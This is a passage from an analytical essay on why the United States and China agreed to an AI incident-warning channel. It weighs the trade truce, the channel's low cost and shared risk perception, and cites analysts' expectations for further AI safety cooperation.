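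China threatened countermeasures, but Xi still talked to Trump about AI safety. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that on 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting certain critical minerals to the United States.

All this covers little more than a week, and the trade truce also held during that time. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it collapses and the two governments keep warning each other about AI incidents, the shared-risk explanation will look much stronger. If the warnings stop along with the trade talks, the channel was probably part of the truce all along.

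### Other reasons to agree

Both governments may have agreed to the measures because they cost so little. In the invented game from earlier, both states build when each would lose 20 in a disaster, and each expects to lose 3.8 (19 per cent of 20). If a warning through the channel saved a tenth of that, the channel would be worth 0.38 to each of them. If they thought each project had only a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, it would still be worth about 0.04, and a channel costs very little to run. Governments should therefore want one whether they think the danger is large or small. The agreement shows that both see some danger, but it is almost no evidence of whether either is frightened enough to accept a limit.

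Having only two parties must also have helped. In Geneva, 128 states had to find wording that none of them would block, and Russia could delay everyone over procedure, whereas Trump and Xi needed only each other's agreement. But their governments want different things from the dialogue. White House science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios said that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Guo called it an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone and wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. The two governments couldn't agree on one name for AI either, though Beijing said it "respects" the American term "super intelligence", according to Mint.

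The trade truce explains the timing fairly well, but not why the two countries chose incident warnings. The AI talks began inside trade negotiations, and Bessent worked on both with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China also has a strong reason to keep Trump friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop American export controls from escalating and that Trump is Xi's best option for doing so. An agreement on AI gave both presidents something to announce, but a student exchange or a joint research fund would have done that too.

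The United States and China can hold such talks without a friendship between their leaders, as they did in 2024 under the Biden administration. Trump would probably still credit his friendship with Xi for the current arrangement. The Straits Times reports that he told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. If the arrangement does depend on their friendship, it could be at risk when Trump leaves office in about two years.

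The truce and the small concessions required of each government explain why the two agreed now and why they agreed to so little. The shared danger helps explain why they chose this subject, but it isn't needed to explain why they agreed to something.

### What analysts expect

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The model by Roussel and colleagues is consistent with his view, since a state that is slightly behind often has the most to gain from racing. McGuire still sees some value in the dialogue, because it could help each government understand the risks and build confidence.

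Other specialists also have modest hopes. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA before the Shenzhen summit that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson didn't expect a breakthrough at the summit either, but thought even a small agreement could be built on. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The United States could pursue both aims through hotlines and test methods, but could hardly do so by limiting its most advanced systems.

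Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that this instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible where formal regulation fails. He writes that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. He published this in August, and the two governments held their first AI talks the following month, though they had agreed to do so before he wrote.

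Greminger supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. States would agree on which risks are extreme, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together. He cites the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation as evidence that rivals can cooperate against shared threats. The ozone agreement succeeded partly because substitutes for CFCs were already being developed, while climate agreements have been much weaker. Minimum safeguards for AI could be cheap if they require a company to test a dangerous system, or very expensive if they require it to stop building the system.

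Another obstacle to the compact is that Washington has rejected global governance of AI, even while talking to Beijing. A bilateral version is less far-fetched now that Trump has promised joint guardrails. If he and Xi agree in writing to limit frontier systems, in Miami or later, McGuire's estimate will have been too low. A written procedure for the incident channel would be consistent with that estimate.
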